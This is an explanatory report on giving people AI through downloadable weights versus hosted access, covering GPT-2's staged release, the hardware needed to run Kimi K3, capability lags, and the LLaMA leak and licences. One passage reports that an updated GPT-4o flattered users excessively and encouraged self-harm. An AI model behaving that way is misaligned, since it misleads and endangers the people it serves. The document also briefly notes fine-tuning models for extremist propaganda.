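# Giving everyone a copy of advanced AI, compared with how access to AI models is controlled today

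## What is a copy of an AI model, and how else can people be given its use?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a set of computer files. Copying them costs almost nothing, so a developer could in principle give everyone a copy. Some developers come close to this by publishing their models for anyone to download. Others, including the makers of the strongest models, keep the files on their own servers and let people use the models through accounts. This choice largely determines who can alter a model later and whether anyone can take it back.

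### What is in the file

Calling a model a "program" is a little misleading, because ordinary software consists of instructions that people wrote, while a model consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the values that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The code that goes with the weights is short. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program of about 4,000 lines that trains a small language model from scratch, which is harder than running one.

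GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to *开放权重模型比较*, a running comparison of downloadable models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At one byte per weight, GPT-2 would fit on a phone, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 2.8 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a large external hard drive.

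Running a finished model is called inference. In a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its weights for each fragment. Because the largest models need far more computing hardware than a household has, a person may be unable to run a model even if its file fits on their hard drive.

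Training finds the weights. A computer starts with arbitrary numbers, has the model predict the next word in some real text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The finished file does not store the text itself, although models can memorise pieces of it.

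Training a large model is expensive, and running it costs extra. Two students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 1,900 times as many weights as GPT-2. But a developer pays for a training run once. Every later copy costs as much as a download, and whoever receives one gets the result of the whole run. The recipient can also change how the model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new material, for a small fraction of the original training cost.

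### Handing over the file, or lending its use

"Giving people AI" can mean giving them a model's weights, or keeping the weights on a server and letting people send it requests. They can do this through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Someone typing into ChatGPT, for example, is using a model without having a copy of its weights.

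*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the standard account of this distinction. It describes a model as both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building another one. Biology has a precedent in laboratories that print DNA to order, which supply customers with the DNA they request but keep the printer and can screen the orders.

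Shevlane argues that publishing most of a model's file and holding back the dangerous part does not give users limited access, because they have either too little to run the model at all or enough to do whatever they like with it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive output of their chatbot, DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, while everyone else could not use it at all. Whoever publishes a file also cannot revoke it, and recipients can pass it on to people the publisher would never have chosen.

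Structured access has an obvious drawback: somebody has to control who can use the model. To the charge that this centralises power in technology companies, Shevlane replies that companies could hand the decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. That answers only part of the objection, because access would still be controlled centrally, even if by different people.

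### The steps between closed and open

There are several levels of access between a secret model and a fully public one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the usual reference, sorted the generative systems announced from 2018 to 2022 into six levels. The table uses similar levels, but splits them slightly differently to show where control passes from one party to another.

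| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | Nothing, or a few published samples | Everything |
| Selected partners | A private connection, or a copy under contract | Choose the partners; cut off connections, though not copies |
| Public app or API | Answers to requests | Watch, limit or refuse requests; change or withdraw the model |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus a customised version that stays on the server | The same, and inspect the customisation |
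| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and alter | Set licence terms; publish newer versions |
| Weights with code and data | The means to rebuild the model as well | The same |

Solaiman puts DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen at the closed end. Their makers described them publicly but let nobody outside use them. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are examples of hosted access. GPT-J, GPT-Neo and BLOOM are at the open end. The research collective EleutherAI made the first two and also published its training data. BLOOM is a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open.

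A developer can move a model from a public API back to a handful of partners, or switch it off, in an afternoon. Nobody can do either once people have downloaded the weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. The largest loss of control therefore comes between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, and most of the argument about release is about that step.

Solaiman's scheme includes a separate choice between access open to anyone and "gated" access, which is restricted to approved people. Gating works tolerably for a hosted model, where the developer can revoke an account, but badly for a download. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Hosted models can leak information too. Outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's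 GPT-3 models, which the company had not disclosed, by querying them through the API.

A developer can also offer the same model in several ways, either at once or on a schedule. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It released the weights on 4 November, and Artificial Analysis now lists 22 services that run the model for paying customers. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is available both as a hosted service and as a download, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. A hosted model can therefore be open-weight. A model is closed, rather than open-weight, if only the developer and perhaps a few partners have its weights. Many people who use an open-weight model do so on somebody else's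 server, without downloading the weights.

### Why "open weights" is not "open source"

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source", though most such models fall short of what the term means in software, where anyone can read a program's source code, change it and redistribute it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and training data, since somebody would need both to build the model again. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" releases leave these out, and they use "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. *AI openness*, an article from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly divides a model into code, documentation and data (which includes the weights), each of which a developer can release or withhold separately. Licence terms may also restrict what users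 do with a model they download.

Without the training data, an outside researcher cannot check what a model learned from, or reproduce the model. Missing training data and code matter much less for control, because a person with the weights and suitable hardware can still run the model, retrain it and pass it on. According to the OECD, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) in 2025.

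### GPT-2, the first model held back

Until 2019, researchers usually published their models. On 14 February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It released only a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale.

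*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) called the decision unusual for a field that shared its models freely, and described academic language researchers' response as largely negative. Some of them thought OpenAI wanted media attention. Half a year later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that people were still divided over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

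OpenAI then released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, nine months after the announcement. Between releases, four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one, and OpenAI took the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

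While OpenAI held back GPT-2, other people reproduced it, and any one of them could make the model public by releasing a copy. OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could do this, and that it hoped to keep their number small at first and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. One student in Munich planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that they had matched many of GPT-2's results with no earlier experience in language modelling. They put their weights online in August, about three months before OpenAI released its own.

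When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while granting that it could not be aware of every threat. This is more likely because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth abusing than because the delay worked. The Brown replica had been public since August, and no visible wave of misuse had followed. Solaiman and colleagues also found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without a lot of human supervision. If unreliability was the reason, the episode is weak evidence about what happens when capable models are released.

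It did change practice, and a few other laboratories copied the staged approach within months. OpenAI offered the successor, GPT-3, to approved users through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of the same worry about disinformation. Shevlane treated that service as an early case of structured access. OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025, with a family of downloadable models called GPT-OSS.

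### Where things stand in late 2026

The strongest model the public can use is hosted. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that puts the results of many tests on a single scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States, had 323, which put it 177 days behind.

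Ergo was the only one of the five highest-ranked open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' page in early December that did not come from a Chinese company. In April 2026, before Ergo existed, Chinese developers held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

The three-month lag is an average over very different tasks. Figures that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 77.9% on one software engineering test, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7%, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% and Astra scored 67.9%. Amazon also ran private tasks from its own businesses, which no outside developer could have trained for, and Kimi scored 58.6 to Opus 5.5's 85.3. A model that people download can therefore be nearly equal to one they use through an account for some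 jobs and far behind it for others. The comparison also leaves out models that developers keep for internal use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with those models.

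## Could everyone run a copy of an advanced model?

A recent phone or laptop can run a small model. Almost nobody could run one of the largest models at home, and the world does not have nearly enough chips for each person to run a copy. The makers of the strongest closed models keep the models' sizes secret, but Moonshot AI publishes the sizes of its Kimi models, which is enough to work out what hardware a copy needs.

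### One copy of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for download in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the later K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training. K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights, so the calculations are the same for both models.

The size of the file in bytes is the number of weights, times the bits that store each weight, divided by eight:

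- At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for trained models: 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 terabytes.
- At 4 bits per weight: 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 terabytes.

Moonshot publishes K3 at 4 bits per weight. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it normally reduces quality somewhat, because 4 bits can only distinguish 16 values and the software has to round every weight to one of them. Moonshot limited this loss by rounding the weights during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, rather than the round figure of 1.4, because the format also stores some scaling factors and keeps parts of the model at higher precision.

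Getting the file is the easy part. The 1.4-terabyte file takes 31 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second and about three hours on a gigabit connection. It fits on a 2-terabyte drive.

Running it is much harder. A computer has to read a large part of the weights for every token it produces (a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one), so the weights need to sit in fast memory rather than on a drive. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Eighteen of them would just hold 1.4 terabytes, but the real file needs 20, and the conversation itself takes up memory too. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, one user put the requirement at about 21. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists a configuration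 with two linked servers of newer H200 chips. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, for a total of 16 chips and about 2.3 terabytes of memory.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and progress in AI. At an assumed $25,000 each, 21 H100s would cost $525,000, not including servers, networking and cooling. The Hugging Face user thought the most economical choice was a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia that have 128 gigabytes of memory each and sold for about $4,000 at launch in 2025. The cluster would cost about $64,000, which a small company or a very keen hobbyist could afford, but it is much slower than the H100s.

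### Eight billion copies

Running a copy for each of the world's eight billion people, at 21 H100s per copy, would take 168 billion H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. In November 2026, Epoch published a measurement showing that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach the equivalent of about 52 million H100s by the end of the year, and giving everyone a copy would still take more than 3,000 times as many. That stock could hold about 2.5 million copies of K3, or one for every 3,200 people.

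This comparison slightly understates the capacity of newer chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an "H100-equivalent" measures how many operations a chip can perform per second, but holding a model depends on memory. Several newer chips have more memory per unit of computing power than the H100, but less than twice as much, which is far too little to close a 3,000-fold shortfall.

The chips alone would cost $4.2 quadrillion, or more than 35 years of the world's economic output. Running them all at full power would take roughly 30 times as much electricity as the world generates. Even the DGX Spark version would cost about $500 trillion, or over four years of output. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold every year, it would reach 168 billion H100-equivalents in a little over eight years, but that pace is unlikely to last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The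 Epoch Brief* that growth in the computing power sold each quarter has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024.

The existing chips are also unevenly spread. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, where about six and a half billion people live.

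### How fast can one person's copy run?

If someone does get K3 onto their own machine, its speed in tokens per second can't exceed the chip's memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read from memory per second) divided by the bytes of weights the chip must read for each token.

K3 uses only some of its weights for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its layers contain 896 blocks of weights called experts, and a small routing component picks 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion weights in use for any one token, including the parts that always run. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 52 gigabytes. Using every weight for every token would raise that to 1,400 gigabytes and make the model run about 27 times more slowly on the same hardware. The file still has to include all the experts, because the next token may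 need any of them.

Dividing typical bandwidths by 52 gigabytes gives the limits for K3. The last column shows the limits for a model with 8 billion weights. That model uses all its weights for every token, and they take up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the bandwidths are divided by 4 gigabytes instead.

| Where the weights sit | Bandwidth, GB per second | K3, tokens per second | 8-billion-weight model, tokens per second |
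| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast solid-state drive | 7 | 0.13 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary desktop memory | 90 | 1.7 | 23 |
| DGX Spark | 273 | 5 | 68 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 64 | 840 |

Of the machines in the table, only the one with the drive could hold K3 by itself. When several chips hold parts of the model and take turns, the limit is roughly that of one chip. When they all read at the same time, their bandwidths add up, but they lose time sending each other results. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) therefore compares AI chips for inference on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw computing speed.

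The first row shows that a person can technically run K3 on a home computer by reading the weights from the drive as the model runs. It would produce a token about every seven seconds, so a 500-token answer would take about an hour. But K3 always writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and a hard question could easily take 10,000 tokens, or about 20 hours. Keeping the most frequently used weights in ordinary memory would help somewhat, as would speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass.

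A middle option is an old server with a lot of ordinary memory. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, another Hugging Face discussion, proposes two second-hand server processors, with a graphics card sharing the work. A processor of that generation reads about 200 gigabytes per second, which allows about four tokens per second, or twice that if both processors can work in parallel. Four tokens per second is slower than most people read, but usable for a patient person.

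### Why one shared copy can serve thousands

People who use a hosted model need far less hardware each, for two reasons.

If everyone had their own copy, each copy would be idle nearly all the time. Someone who asks 20 questions a day, each of which takes the model 30 seconds to answer, keeps it busy for ten of the 1,440 minutes in a day. About 144 such people could share one copy if they took turns perfectly. In practice the number is lower, because people ask questions at the same time and a provider needs spare capacity for busy hours.

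The other reason is that a server can process many requests together. For a single user of K3, the chips read 52 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. If 1,000 users each ran their own copy, the chips would read 52,000 gigabytes to give everyone their next token. A server that handles the 1,000 requests at once can read each weight once and use it for every request that needs it. Even if the requests together use all 896 experts in each layer, the server reads 1,400 gigabytes, 37 times less. Each request uses 16 experts per layer, so each expert serves about 18 requests on average, compared with one in a private copy.

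Memory limits how many users a server can batch together, because the server also has to store and read some data about each user's conversation. Moonshot reduced this problem by using a different kind of attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) in 69 of K3's 93 layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) classes it as linear attention, which keeps a compact running state instead of the record of every earlier token that ordinary attention keeps. Bigger batches also make each user wait longer. Artificial Analysis, which tests how many AI agents a system can serve at once, finds that adding agents raises the total output but slows each one down. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips to serve K3 efficiently, several times the number needed just to hold the weights.

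Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch. At that price, the $525,000 needed to buy 21 H100s would pay for 35 billion output tokens, which would last a person using 100,000 a day about 950 years. This estimate leaves out the smaller charge for input tokens and the cost of electricity for a private copy.

OpenAI's hardware gives a better idea of how many users can share a chip in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). About half of its computing in 2025 went to serving around one billion users, and the other half to research and training. The half that served users works out to about one H100-equivalent per 1,150 users. At that ratio, serving all eight billion people would take about 7 million, less than half of what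 was already running at the end of 2025.

So the world could probably give everyone an account for occasional chatbot use today. OpenAI does not disclose how large its models are, but many of its users presumably get small, cheap ones. People who have AI agents working for them all day use vastly more computing than people who ask a few questions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, about one for every four people, assuming they run on cheap models. According to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, even though supply is growing very fast. Li, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as fast as raw computing power. If everyone wanted a full-time agent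 based on a top model, sharing would not be enough either.

### Smaller copies

Everyone could run a copy only if the model were much smaller. Quantisation has already achieved much of the size reduction it can for K3. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 made the file four times smaller. Using 2 bits would still leave 0.7 terabytes, and rounding each weight to one of four values would harm the model more. The mixture-of-experts design makes K3 faster but not smaller.

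The remaining option is a model with fewer weights. A developer can train one on the outputs of a larger model. This is called distillation, and it usually gives better results than training a small model on ordinary text alone. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest takes up less than a gigabyte and the largest takes up 35 gigabytes. The smaller of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models has 21 billion weights and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

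It is physically possible to give everyone a copy of an AI model, but the model would be well short of the best. Eight billion copies of a 4-gigabyte model would need 32 exabytes of memory, a large part of which people already own in their phones and computers. The same number of copies of K3 would need 350 times as much memory. A small model cannot hold as many facts as a large one, so it may know much less about obscure subjects even if it scores well on a reasoning test.

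### How far behind are the models people can download?

Someone who does have a data centre could run the best downloadable model, which is between two and seven months behind the best closed one, according to most recent measurements.

Since January 2026, the leading open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months and 7 points, so it has widened slightly, if at all. A report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, also put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

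Raschka used a different index, which put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka also measured how far behind each major open-weight model was on the day its weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, K3 95, K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. There is no obvious trend. These figures make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than Epoch's average does, because a model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 within a month.

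Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests. New models all score close to full marks on an old test, which hides the differences between them, and old models all score close to zero on a new one. Both indices are meant to avoid this problem by linking many tests on one scale.

Both indices also leave out unreleased models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that the true gap is probably larger than the measured one as a result. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, and this seems to matter a good deal, since K3.1 Pro did far worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private tasks.

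Some comparisons make the closed models look worse than they are. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 35. But Fable 5 hit a "fallback" on 35% of the tasks, meaning that a weaker model answered in its place, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, compared with 53.3 for Fable 5. Moonshot's announcement ranked K3 behind both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". K3.1 Pro, which has no more weights than K3, later scored 61.2% on one of Moonshot's internal coding tests, up from K3's 55.95%. The owner of a machine that runs K3 could have upgraded to it in November with another long download.

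The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a version of Epoch's index made up of cybersecurity tests. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on this index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If a closed developer restricts a capability because it is dangerous, the restriction lasts roughly half a year before somebody publishes a model that can do the same.

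### How long until it runs at home?

These lags are for models that anyone can download, but not everyone can necessarily run them, as K3 shows. Models that fit on a home computer take longer to catch up. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, which cost about $2,500. It concluded, in the words of its review of that year's work, that frontier capabilities were likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year".

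A closed model first reached K3's score in about April 2026, 95 days before K3's release. If the 2025 pattern holds, a different and much smaller model running on a gaming computer will match that score by about April 2027. This is a guess based on test scores, and small models are particularly likely to look better on tests than in use. The best closed models will also have improved by then, so giving everyone a copy that runs at home would give them something like the best AI of the previous year.

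Most people do not own a gaming computer, and a shortage of memory chips is now making all devices more expensive. AI data centres are buying the same kind of chips that a home computer needs to hold a model.

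## Can a published model be withdrawn, traced or held to its licence?

A developer can delete a model from its own page, but it cannot delete the copies other people already have. Researchers can often tell whether one set of weights was derived from another, but nobody can list where all the copies are. Licences have some effect on large companies but very little on people who don't disclose that they are using the model.

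### Where the copies go

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For 2026 up to mid-August, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba (TNW, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion. Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

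Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist, because these figures count downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face records a download whenever anything requests a model's files. Automated software tests repeatedly fetch the same small models, which inflates the total. But the total misses the copies a company makes across its servers after a single download, and the models people get from other sites, such as Alibaba's platform, ModelScope. About three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of which would run on a laptop.

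People also publish altered versions, called derivatives. Hugging Face's August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to an extract that Constellation Research published. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. A Hugging Face table with a lower total for Qwen, 134,553, lists 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models and 9,564 quantised ones. Adapters are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it.

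Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 descendants of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two steps removed from an original.

Most of these models are obscure, and about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face's spring report (2026). But models from independent developers made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and many of those developers specialise in shrinking and repackaging other people's models. A large share of users therefore get their copy of a model from someone other than the company that trained it.

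Other companies also start hosting a model almost immediately. On the day Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, seven providers already offered it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts (Willison, 2026).

### Deleting the original, or fixing it

If Alibaba deleted a Qwen model from Hugging Face, programs that fetch it from that page every time they start would fail, and anyone who had only an adapter would have no model to load it onto. But anyone with a copy could upload it again, and Alibaba's usual licences allow this. People who had already downloaded the model could keep running it, because that doesn't involve contacting Alibaba.

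*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its servers, and users got it without doing anything. The company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two downloadable GPT-OSS models, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

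To fix a flaw in an open-weight model, its developer has to publish new weights, and each user has to hear about the problem and download the replacement. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the work on the new one, so a corrected Granite 3.1 would leave its 146 descendants unchanged. If the flaw is that the model helps with something harmful, people who want that help have a reason to keep the old version.

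Withdrawal would work better for a very large model than for a small one. Few people have the hardware for K3, so most of its users depend on hosts and would lose access if those hosts stopped offering it. Anyone with a copy and a suitable cluster could still run it.

Models also fall out of use without being withdrawn. Hugging Face's spring report puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks. This loss of interest does more to retire old models than any withdrawal could, but it does little to prevent misuse, because a model that can do something harmful can still do it after other people have stopped using it.

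Casper and colleagues discuss two ways a developer could build in the ability to revoke copies. It could tie the weights to specific secure chips, which would require everyone to own such chips. Or it could publish the weights in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares each user's input. The second method relies on homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Current systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 is roughly 100,000 times too big. In either case users could not run the model independently, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

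Supporters of open weights do not dispute this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restricting such models, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Google, had signed it by 3 August. The two sides disagree about whether irreversibility is a good enough reason not to publish.

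### The LLaMA leak

The best-known attempt to withdraw a set of model weights failed. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta chose a non-commercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

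This lasted a week. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that somebody then posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also send pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. At 16 bits per weight, the four models together take up about 236 gigabytes, which is small enough to download over a home connection. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta to add the link to its LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run a quantised version of the smallest model on a laptop.

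Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It defended its release strategy and began sending takedown requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the models. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, which were the project and all the copies other users had made of it.

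The project's owner then filed a counter-notice, arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the material unless the copyright owner starts legal action. GitHub restored the material. Meta had apparently taken no further legal steps by early 2024, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. The torrent remained available throughout.

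Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". The model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes. The leak may have contributed to that decision, though Meta had wanted to share its models widely from the start.

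The LLaMA leak is a fair test of whether a company can recall weights, but the model was too weak by current standards to show how much harm a leak can do. K3's file is less than seven times the size of the LLaMA package, so it would spread in much the same way, although far fewer people could run it.

### What the licences require

A model licence sets out what people may do with the weights. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences from open-source software. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are a family of licences that ban particular uses. BLOOM and the first public version of Stable Diffusion both came with a RAIL licence.

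| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama | RAIL (Stable Diffusion's version) | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial use | Free | Free | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Free | Free, except for larger companies that sell access to models |
| Changing and sharing the weights | Allowed | Allowed; users must mark changed files | Allowed under the same licence | Allowed if the bans go with them | Allowed |
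| Banned uses | None | None | A list, including spam and impersonation | A list, including harming minors | None, beyond obeying the law |
| Credit | Keep the notice | Keep the notices | Display "Built with Llama" | Keep the notices | Keep the notice; big products must display "Kimi K3" |
| Ending the licence | No clause | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents | Meta can end it after a breach and require deletion | Developer may restrict use that breaks the terms | No clause |

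Alibaba has released many of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, including Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. This licence lets users build a business on the model and keep their modified weights private. Unlike the MIT licence, it also explicitly licenses the contributors' relevant patents to users.

ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* lists the 700-million-user threshold among the licence's main provisions. The threshold applies to a company's user count on the day Meta releases a version, so it affects a few very large rivals but not a start-up that passes the limit later. Licensees own the modifications they make, but ConductAtlas notes that they must delete the underlying Llama weights if Meta ends the licence after a breach. The Llama 4 licence also withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European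 Union.

Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developer has no remote connection to a file on somebody's computer, so it cannot restrict use of that file remotely.

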